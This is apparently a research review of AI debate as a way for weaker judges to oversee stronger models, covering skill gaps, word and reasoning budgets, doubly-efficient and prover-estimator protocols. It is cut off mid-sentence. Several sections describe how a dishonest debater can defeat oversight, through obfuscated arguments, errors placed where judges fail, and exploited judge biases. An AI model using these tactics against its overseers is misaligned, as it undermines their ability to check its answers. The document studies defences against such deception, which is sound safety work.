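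An experiment could test this with two models whose ratings differ by a known amount. Each model would argue for the correct answer in half of the debates, with limits of 75, 150 and 300 words for both sides. If accuracy when the weaker model is honest rose from 40% at 75 words to 50% at 300, the longer limit might be making up for some of the gap between the models. By a rough calculation, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 390 such debates at each limit. Debates between copies of the same model, run for each of the two, would show whether the longer limit had changed the truth advantage instead.

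The same experiment could give only the weaker debater extra words as a handicap. In Khan and colleagues' tournament of 100-, 200- and 300-word arguments, longer arguments earned higher ratings, so a large enough handicap would probably equalize the debaters' win rates. But if some of that improvement came from the judge's verbosity bias, the extra words would help the weaker debater just as much when it was lying. The debaters would then win equally often, but the judge's verdicts would be less reliable. The test of a handicap should be whether it raises accuracy when the weaker debater is honest by more than it lowers accuracy when that debater is dishonest.

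### Matching debaters by rating

A more direct remedy is to match debaters only with opponents of similar strength. This is practical because overall ratings can be calculated without knowing which answers were correct. They depend only on how often the judge picks each debater when both argue both sides. If two debaters have equal strength but different truth advantages, the formula predicts the same judge accuracy whichever one is honest, because accuracy depends on the average of their truth advantages.

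The debaters have to be closely matched in strength. With a truth advantage of 100 points, accuracy stays above 60% only if the strength gap is less than about 30 points. A debater with a 30-point lead wins only 54% of debates, and it takes over 500 debates to distinguish that reliably from an even contest. Each match in Khan and colleagues' tournament had 582 debates, because the debaters argued each of the 291 questions twice, swapping sides. A careful experimenter can therefore achieve this precision with models, but doing so with human debaters would be very expensive.

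A debater's rating may not hold when the judge changes. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts ranked fourth of twenty when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5 judged. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo had selected those drafts according to its own preferences, which the other judges didn't share. Debaters who are evenly matched when a model judges them in testing may therefore be unequal when people make the final decision.

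Ratings also average over questions. If one debater is better at chemistry and the other at law, they can have the same overall rating and still be badly mismatched in every debate on either subject. Self-play avoids this, apart from the effect of belief, because both copies have the same strengths. The disadvantage is that they also share blind spots. If neither copy notices the decisive passage in a story, the honest one can't quote it, whereas a different model might have found it.

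### Swapping sides and judging both debates

Researchers already have debaters swap sides to measure skill fairly, and the same procedure can help decide a single question when the debaters are unequal. The stronger debater argues for answer X and the weaker one for Y, and then they debate again with the answers swapped. If the judge picks X both times, X won regardless of who defended it. If the judge picks the stronger debater both times, the two verdicts contradict each other, and the supervisor learns that skill probably decided the outcome.

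In the earlier example, with a truth advantage of 100 points and a gap of 150, the judge is right 81% of the time when the stronger debater is honest and 43% of the time when the weaker one is. If the two verdicts are independent, both are correct on 35% of questions and both are wrong on 11%. The verdicts therefore agree on 46% of questions, and when they agree, they are correct 76% of the time.

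The 76% doesn't depend on the strength gap. The odds of a correct verdict are 10^((100 + 150)/400) in one debate and 10^((100 − 150)/400) in the other. Multiplying them gives the odds that the answer is correct when both verdicts agree. The gap cancels out, leaving 10^(200/400), or about 3.2 to 1, which is 76%. But the verdicts agree less often as the gap grows. They agree on 54% of questions with no gap, 46% with a gap of 150 and 29% with a gap of 300.

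Real verdicts on the same question aren't independent. If the correct answer is hard to support with quotations, the honest side is likely to lose both debates, and the agreed answer will be wrong more often than this calculation predicts. The method also leaves many questions undecided, which may be acceptable if a person can investigate them, but not if the supervisor needs a verdict on every question.

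A supervisor could use the judge's confidence to settle some undecided cases. If the judge gives X a 90% chance when the stronger debater defends it and a 30% chance when the weaker one does, the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 7. Their geometric mean is about 2 to 1 in favour of X, or 66%. This works only if the judge's probabilities are meaningful. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were overconfident, and that GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict. Human judges in the same study were slightly underconfident, so their probabilities would be safer to combine.

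Repeating a debate without swapping sides can lower accuracy when one debater is stronger. In Khan and colleagues' main test with people, each judge read a newly generated debate, and pooling up to six judgments on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Repetition helped because most individual verdicts were correct. If an honest debater wins 43% of debates against a stronger liar, a majority vote over five independent debates would pick the correct answer only 37% of the time. The supervisor might also trust the wrong answer more after seeing a clearer majority for it.

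## Can an honest debater win with less time or computing power?

A debater may be stronger because it has thought for longer. Word limits don't restrict thinking, so experimenters who want to equalise it need another rule, such as a time limit or a cap on computation. Theorists have instead tried to write rules under which the honest debater needs so little computation that an opponent's extra resources don't matter.

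### Time limits and fast delivery

A debater can spend a minute or a week on a 150-word argument, and the judge sees 150 words either way. A time limit on written debate restricts how long the debater can think, but not how long the argument can be. In spoken debate, a time limit restricts how long the debater can speak, so the number of words depends on how fast they talk.

Some American competitive debaters speak extremely fast, a practice called spreading (from "speed" and "reading"). Unanswered arguments count against a side in these contests, so a fast speaker can win by making more arguments than the opponent has time to address.

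Suppose the negative side in a Lincoln-Douglas debate speaks at 200 words a minute and the affirmative at 110. The affirmative then has 440 words to answer the negative's first speech, because the reply lasts four minutes, while the negative's speech lasts seven minutes and contains 1,400 words. Both sides have equal time over the whole debate, but the faster speaker delivers 2,600 words and the slower one 1,430.

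A spectator at a high-school tournament described a contest at about these speeds, which the faster speaker won. One contest proves little, and researchers who tested whether faster speakers do better in tournaments found no support for the idea. But if most competitors already speak fast, speed may have little effect on who wins among them.

One set of Lincoln-Douglas debate rules encourages judges to warn debaters who speak too fast, and to give a loss to anyone who ignores the warning, even if that debater had the better arguments. Written debate with a word limit avoids this problem because debaters can't gain an advantage by speaking faster.

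### Elapsed time, hidden reasoning and discarded drafts

An experimenter can limit an AI debater's response time, the number of tokens it uses for hidden reasoning, or the number of drafts it writes and discards. These limits can have very different effects. Suppose two debaters each submit 100 words, or about 130 tokens, and generate 50 tokens a second. One reasons at length and writes a single draft. The other reasons briefly, writes 16 drafts in parallel and submits the best.

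| | One long attempt | Sixteen short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning per draft | 8,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Total tokens, including drafts | 8,130 | 10,080 |
| Elapsed time | 163 seconds | 13 seconds |

The debater with 16 drafts uses more tokens but finishes about 13 times sooner, not counting the time to choose a draft. A 30-second limit would stop only the debater with one draft, while a one-draft limit would stop only the other.

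A time limit also favours the debater with faster hardware, since chips that are twice as fast can do twice as much computing before the deadline. A token limit avoids this problem but counts all tokens equally, even though a larger model does more calculation for each one. To give different models equal computing, an experimenter has to count calculations, including those used for discarded drafts.

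Self-play makes it easier to match the debaters' resources, because two copies of a model with the same settings have the same limits, however resources are measured. One copy may still use more than the other. For example, the debaters' instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* set no limit on thinking, so one copy could reason for longer if its side were harder to defend.

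### Has anyone tested unequal reasoning budgets?

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a judged debate in which one debater had a larger reasoning budget than the other. The nearest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared debaters that wrote different numbers of drafts. Extra drafts helped GPT-3.5 a lot and GPT-4-Turbo only a little. Extra drafts are a poor substitute for more reasoning, because a debater that writes 16 short arguments may never work through the long chain of thought that one of them needed.

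*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies the more usual gap, between a weaker judge and the stronger model it supervises on mathematics problems, but its design shows how refuting an argument can take a lot of work. Only the final answer counts, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer, so a critic who finds a flaw may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong.

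*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) accidentally gave reasoning models unequal budgets in multi-agent debate, where several models exchange answers to improve them and none has to defend an assigned side. Its program was supposed to give each reasoning model 40,960 tokens for thinking, but it identified the models by name and missed eight of them, which were left at the default of 4,096.

The smaller budget most harmed the method the researchers compared with debate, in which a model makes nine separate attempts at a question. Many attempts ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation, and the share with a readable answer fell as low as 60%. Debate was less affected because in later rounds the models could start from each other's answers and finish early. The mistake made debate look better than it was. With the correct budgets, the two methods tied, although debate typically used fewer tokens.

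The same mistake could distort a judged debate. If one debater ran out of tokens before reaching its main point, the judge might take the weak argument as a sign that the debater's answer was false. Experimenters should report how many tokens each debater used and how often it hit the limit.

Reading can also use up the tokens a debater has for thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses groups of cooperating models that read and reason within one token limit, so each token they read from another model leaves one less for reasoning. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the prompts of three models had grown to between 100,000 and 112,000 tokens by the third round. The window was 131,072 tokens, which left only about 19,000 to 31,000 of the intended 40,960 for thinking.

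In a judged debate with a shared limit, a debater could leave its opponent less room to think by writing long arguments. A word budget mostly prevents this. At 150 words per argument, an opponent's three arguments take up only about 600 tokens.

A direct test would use two copies of one model, one with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and the other with 16,000, and have each argue both sides. The most useful result would be the judge's accuracy when the honest debater had the smaller budget.

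### Why did Michael and colleagues hide response times?

The debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues could log in and write whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside hours each week for debates to run almost live. Dishonest debaters often took longer, so a judge who saw when each speech arrived could have guessed from the timing who was lying.

Because the platform released the two speeches together, the judge could tell only how long both debaters had taken in total, not which of them had been slow. Hiding this real clue may have made judges less accurate, but the researchers wanted to know whether the arguments led judges to the truth. An AI debater could also easily remove the clue by delaying an easy speech.

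This precaution works only with two debaters, because a lone consultant has nobody to wait for. If delays gave the consultancy judges a clue that the debate judges lacked, debate's real advantage was slightly larger than the 10 points the study measured.

The delays suggest that people had to work harder to defend a false answer. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, partly to make this even harder, because a dishonest debater then had to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. A strict time limit might have added pressure and helped the judge, but they didn't test one. A limit might do little against an AI model that can invent a plausible story in seconds.

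### How does doubly-efficient debate work?

In the theory behind the 2018 proposal, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. For a question 100 symbols long, that could mean 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. An honest debater could have the right answer and still lose because it lacked the computing power to work out its next move.

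Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which defending the truth takes little more computation than solving the problem directly. They call the method doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. There must be a procedure for answering the question, either a computer program or a list of instructions in plain language. Some steps can require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a methodological flaw.

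The simplest version repeatedly cuts the dispute in half, like the prime-counting game. Alice claims that the procedure gives a certain result, and Bob disputes it. They argue about the procedure's state at a given point, meaning everything someone would need to know to continue from there.

1. Alice states what the state was halfway through the procedure.
2. Bob picks the half that he says contains an error.
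3. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, until one step is left.
4. The judge checks that Alice's states are all possible ones and that the last step is correct.

Suppose the procedure adds up a ledger with 1,048,576 entries, one at a time. The state is the current position in the ledger and the running total. The true total is 5,000,000, but Alice claims 5,000,010. She says that the running total after 524,288 entries was 2,400,000. Bob has added up the ledger himself and kept the running totals. His total at that point matches hers, so he picks the second half. Alice then gives a total for the first 786,432 entries that is 10 higher than Bob's, so the error must lie between entries 524,289 and 786,432.

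Each choice halves the number of steps in dispute.

| Halvings | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 halvings, Alice is left claiming that a single entry raised the total from 3,171,204 to 3,171,229. The judge looks up the entry, sees that it is 15, not 25, and rejects her claim.

Bob can always tell which half to pick, because the disputed stretch starts with a state that matches his records and ends with one that doesn't. He picks the second half if the midpoint matches and the first half if it doesn't, so the new stretch also starts with a match and ends with a mismatch. Bob has to run the procedure only once and then make 20 comparisons.

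Unlimited computing power wouldn't help Alice defend a false total. She could use it to choose where to put the error, but there must be an error somewhere, and Bob's comparisons lead him to it. If Alice is honest, she runs the procedure once and reports the true states. Bob can then attack either half at every stage, but he will end up at a step that the judge finds correct.

For a procedure with T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations. The extra factor of log T comes from tracking the position in the procedure. In the ledger example, log₂ T is 20, so the honest debater's work grows from about one million operations to roughly 20 million, which is still manageable.

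### How much do the debaters write, and how much does the judge read?

Giving both debaters the same word limit would serve no purpose in this debate. Alice describes a full state in every round, while Bob only has to say "first" or "second", a total of 20 bits over the whole debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recommends a similar split for experiments with language models, in which one debater proposes and defends a solution and the other looks for flaws in it.

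The judge has to read all 20 midpoints, which is easy when each is a line in a ledger but not when each is a draft of a long contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' second version avoids this problem. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier steps it depends on. Alice may write a million lines while the judge reads only a few, so the limit on a debater's writing can be much higher than the limit on the judge's reading.

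*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a logic circuit of size s can answer a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits. This result limits how much the judge must read, not how much computing the debaters need.

### Completeness and soundness

The formal guarantee has one part for when the correct answer is yes and another for when it is no. Let L be the set of questions whose correct answer is yes, and let x be a question. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. V = 1 means the judge accepts yes. A′ and B′ are any strategies a dishonest Alice or Bob might use.

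Completeness: if x ∈ L, then Pr[V = 1] ≥ c for every B′.

Soundness: if x ∉ L, then Pr[V = 1] ≤ s for every A′.

Completeness means that when the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the answer is no and Bob is honest, the judge accepts yes with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. In the ledger debate, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest debater always wins.

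The honest strategies must run in polynomial time, but A′ and B′ can have unlimited computing power. This guarantee is much stronger than a truth advantage in Elo ratings, which a sufficiently strong liar can always overcome.

Under the theorem, an honest debater can be far weaker than its opponent, but it still needs enough computing power to run the procedure. If Alice can add up the ledger and Bob can't, Bob has to guess at every halving, as in the prime-counting game.

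### What if human judgement varies?

People disagree on questions such as whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the theorem to uncertain steps. In their example, a researcher wants to review studies of caffeine and learning, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a person would see such a flaw, say, 75%.

To get an answer the procedure can continue with, each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is 0.75 or less, the procedure continues as if the study were flawed. A dishonest debater can't influence the result, because the honest one's number is enough to make it random.

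Bob can stop the debate at any step where he disputes Alice's probability, and the judge then puts that question to human raters. If the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

The guarantee in this version is weaker, with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points, but this minimum doesn't fall as the opponent gets stronger. A majority vote over 101 debates would therefore be right at least about 98% of the time, whereas repeating an ordinary debate against a stronger liar can make the verdict worse.

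The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it can still be very large. It depends on K, which measures how sensitive the result is to human judgement. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. When K is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × 150² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million. The judge needs that many to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

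A tighter proof might reduce this figure considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check a version of the theorem with different constants. But the number of answers grows with K², so the method saves little or nothing when the result is very sensitive to each judgement.

### Which assumptions might fail?

The theorems apply only to reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. Checking a ledger meets this condition, and a review of studies with clear rules for including them might too. A question about a character's motives may not, if the answer depends on weighing many small hints together. Alice can propose her own plan and justify it in plain language, but a person must still be able to check each step of the justification. Otherwise, an obfuscated argument may again take far more work to refute than to make.

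The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately, because they can't ask a person about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this. If Bob is honest but wrongly predicts that people would reject one of Alice's steps, he may challenge it and lose.

The judge's reliability may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. The debate ends with a single check, so the judge's mistakes don't accumulate over 20 rounds. But a dishonest debater chooses where to put the error, and will choose a step the judge is likely to get wrong. A judge who correctly judges 99.9% of the steps in a 1,048,576-step procedure would still misjudge about 1,050. The dishonest debater needs only one that changes the result, so the judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of how safe the debate is.

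The theorem for uncertain steps covers random variation between raters, but not errors that most people share. In that theorem, the correct answer is the one that human judgement leads to, even if people are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the open problems, since debaters could learn to exploit them.

A judge can also reach the right verdict but form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can present accurate evidence in a way that affects how the judge interprets it or decides later questions. Checking each step for accuracy doesn't prevent this.

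People check disputed steps only during training. For a system in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so an error stands if Bob is too weak to notice it, or notices it but doesn't object. Engels and colleagues state a similar limitation of their debate experiments, which assume that both debaters really argue against each other.

Experiments have not yet shown whether language models can use these rules to withstand an opponent with far more computing power. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the theory but tests "a narrower prerequisite". Its experiments measure whether a weaker judge recognises correct answers better with debate than with consultancy or the answer alone, on problems whose answers the researchers can verify.

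### Can an interactive proof replace the second debater?

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed removing the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able models with a proper incentive to argue, and that at least one must be truthful. Doubly-efficient debate partly answers this objection because the honest debater doesn't have to match its opponent, but it still needs an honest debater that can run the procedure.

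Their alternative is an interactive proof, in which one AI system tries to convince the judge and the judge tests it with unpredictable challenges. This can't work for every procedure that relies on human judgement. If a single wrong answer can change the result and no opponent points it out, the judge may have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is robust, so its result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

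One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The AI system runs the procedure and records every question for human judgement, with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic code computed from the record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
3. It proves, by a method that a computer can check quickly, that the record matches the code and leads to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks entries at random, and the system reveals them so that the judge can compare them with real human answers.

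If the result would stay the same with 1% of the answers wrong, the judge checks 200 entries. A dishonest system has to falsify more than 1% of the record to change the result, so the chance that all 200 checks miss the false entries is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 600 checks, the chance is at most about 0.2%.

Random checks are much worse at finding a single error. If one entry in 1,048,576 is false, 200 checks have about a 0.02% chance of including it. An honest Bob with enough computing power would point to it directly. The second debater is therefore most useful when one mistake can change the answer.

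Chen and colleagues argue that many tasks are robust or could be made so. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right is not very meaningful. A supervisor could also rephrase each question or ask several people and take the majority answer. This would reduce random mistakes, but not those that most people share.

Legal contracts are a difficult case for this argument. Both papers use them as examples of documents too long for people to check in full, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. A contract in which one comma matters that much is not robust, so checking random passages would probably miss the error.

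The protocol with 200 checks also protects only against a dishonest system with polynomial computing time, because a system with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have other protocols that work against a system with unlimited computing power, but these require more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers. Another of their protocols needs only one check and no robustness, but the answers must follow a polynomial formula of low degree. They suggest that a database could be converted into this form, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be.

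In both approaches, someone must specify the procedure in advance, although in debate an AI system could instead propose one that people can check. Chen and colleagues do not resolve how to verify work when the judge has no description of the procedure, or whether their protocols would be efficient enough for practical use.

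## Can a short rebuttal defeat a long and complicated false argument?

A false claim often takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose each debater has 150 words, a false claim takes 15, and a rebuttal takes 45 because it has to quote and explain the evidence. The dishonest debater can make ten false claims, but the honest one has room to rebut only three, leaving seven unanswered.

| Words per debater | False claims | Rebuttals | Claims left standing |
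|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 300 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 600 | 40 | 13 | 27 |

The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a rebuttal takes more words than the claim it answers. Giving both debaters a larger word budget leaves more claims unanswered. The honest debater would need 450 words to answer all ten claims, with none left for its own case. Debaters with equal budgets therefore can't cover the same number of points.

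### When is one rebuttal enough?

Under the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw. Whether one flaw should be enough depends on how the claims support the answer. If the argument needs all ten claims, refuting one defeats it. But if the claims are separate reasons, the other nine still support the answer, and the dishonest debater can say that the refuted one never mattered. The rules therefore have to make debaters state how their claims support the answer before anyone attacks those claims, and then make the result depend on the claim under attack. The honest debater can then use all 150 words on one claim.

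*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other says one function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

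*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes rules that the two developed by watching people debate. Dishonest debaters had avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the new rules made each debater list its claims and object to the other's. The next round focused on one claim and the objection to it, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Barnes and Christiano needed further rules to counter other tactics.

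| Tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together mislead | The opponent may challenge whether the claims support the answer |
| Making a vague claim and choosing its meaning later | The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next subject |

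Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions instead.

These rules solve the problem of the seven unanswered claims if the honest debater knows which claim is false, but they don't help a debater who knows only that one of them must be false.

### What is an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. They hired judges online and accepted only those who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges were therefore attentive but unable to solve the harder problems. Another person, who didn't see the debate, settled disputes about what a question meant.

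The dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

They explain the method with an example from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

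1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater then defends each claim by splitting it in the same way, using new statements. There are four claims after two rounds of splitting and 1,024 after ten, but only one is false in each case.

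In a physics debate, a debater chooses subclaims that are relevant to the question and sound like something an honest debater would say. If the answer is wrong, each subclaim has about an even chance of being true. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily from them.

In the prime-counting game, Bob had to guess where the error was because only Alice could count primes. Here the debaters can be equally able, because the dishonest one doesn't know where the error is either. For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says such a number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but to say which half is wrong, they would need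 to know something about the factors, and no known method can find those in a reasonable time.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since finding factors is known to be much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. The honest debater can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is true. Checking one step rarely helps the judge, because that step will almost certainly be correct even in a false argument.

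This evidence comes from a small project that published examples of arguments but no accuracy figures. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". In 2025, Barnes wrote that the method might not work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The experiments show that people can build such arguments, but they don't show how often AI debaters would build them.

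### Why doesn't a different word budget help?

With a larger budget, the honest debater could express doubt about more steps, but still couldn't say which one was wrong. The judge could check every step if both debaters wrote out their arguments in full. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if this is feasible, the supervisor doesn't need a debate, and could instead have a model trained to imitate human judgement check the two arguments.

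Writing out the full argument may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may have a short way of reaching an answer, while the version people can check has far too many steps for the system to produce. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation only when the debaters can produce that longer version.

A lower word limit doesn't prevent obfuscation, because the dishonest debater never has to write out the whole argument. In a debate that follows one claim at a time, each step only splits the current claim into two new ones. At 15 words a claim, ten steps take 300 words and lead to one of 1,024 possible end points. An honest debater who has to guess at every step has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

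Fewer rounds would limit the number of splits but also rule out true arguments that need many steps. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. In one, the largest disagreement over any final claim was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A judge who distrusted all long arguments would reject these honest arguments along with the false ones.

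Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish a claim only if random checks could find a flaw in the argument for it. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of errors would make it fail, and later protocols rely on robustness.

### How does prover-estimator debate work?

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the prover, Alice, gives an argument, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each part of it is to be true. The honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument.

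1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is correct.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach one that a human judge can check.

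If Alice says that Bob's final probability is too low, she scores 1 minus that probability when the claim is true and 0 minus that probability when it is false. If she says it is too high, the signs are reversed. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with eight subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 7/8 (0.875) probability of being true. Alice picks one and says its probability is too low. Seven times out of eight the subclaim is true and she gains 0.125. One time in eight it is false and she loses 0.875. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high", so Bob has neutralised the argument without finding the flaw.

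Now suppose Alice is honest and knows all eight subclaims are true, but Bob still gives each a probability of 87.5%. For each one, she says "too low" and gains 0.125. The scores therefore distinguish a prover who knows her subclaims are true from one who is guessing, even though their arguments may look the same to the judge.

Each earlier round also has a score for consistency. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 90%. If Alice had said that 20% was too low, she gains the difference of 0.7. This stops Bob from rejecting a conclusion while accepting everything that supports it. The possible scores grow from round to round, so if Bob lies early and has to tell the truth later, Alice gains more than she lost.

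In the example with eight subclaims, if Alice knows which subclaim is false and Bob doesn't, she can pick a true one and gain 0.125 every time, just as an honest prover would. The protocol therefore depends on the debaters being roughly equal, even though it gives them different roles. In the discussion that followed *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving acknowledged that a stronger or very different model could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. He said that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which the researchers expect to achieve by using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context.

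### Which arguments are stable enough?

A dishonest Bob can also exploit uncertainty. If a conclusion needs all eight subclaims, he can call it false while giving each subclaim a probability of 87.5%, as if exactly one were wrong. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but only 12.5 percentage points off on each subclaim. If he does the same in the next round, he is less than two points off, and Alice has very little to gain by challenging him.

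The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion. A number, ρ (rho), measures this. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, because 40 out of 60 do. The conclusion fails only if at least ten of the 40, or a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the same mistake affects many studies. By contrast, a proof that needs all 40 of its steps has a ρ of 40, so a 2% chance of error in each step could mean an 80% chance that the proof fails.

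Instability also slows training. If claims split into subclaims over d levels, researchers may need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With three levels, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 64,000 when ρ is 40.

The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. In July 2026, a corrected version with three additional authors replaced that definition with the one above.

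### What does the theorem guarantee?

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has. If Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly as often as possible.

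Bob can limit a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, so instability makes the method less useful rather than less safe. Alice may lose with a true argument if she can't find a stable way to present it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

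The guarantee applies to an average over many questions, so it gives developers a way to reward debaters in training but doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any particular question. It also assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The limit on Bob's computation is higher than the phrase "comparable to their dishonest opponent" suggests. It grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into very few parts. She couldn't list 60 studies at once, for example, although she could group them. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because each step needs the correct answers.

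Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Her original problem was to tell long true arguments from long false ones. A protocol that rejects both is safe, but it can't use a true argument in which every step matters. She wrote this before the correction, which allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level. But an argument that needs all of its many steps still has a large ρ.

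Another reader asked what would happen if human judges shared a bias, such as rating pleasant claims as more probable. Bob could predict their biased answers, but those answers might contradict each other, and Alice could then win by choosing claims that exposed the contradiction. Irving agreed that shared bias was a serious problem and said it would also affect a judge who checked the whole argument.

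### Has anyone tried it with language models?

Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, and larger models checked the final claims. They updated the estimator at every training step and the prover at every fifth.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role reliably. With the smallest model (one billion parameters), the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average score was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no steady improvement either. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one debate after training, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

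Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from this kind of training, rather than to scale. But their experiment can't rule out scale as the cause, since the largest model was small and trained for only 120 steps. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation. The provers couldn't write relevant subclaims, so the experiment couldn't test whether an estimator resists misleading ones.

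### What does a newer protocol improve?

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give Bob a simpler job. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then do one of two things:

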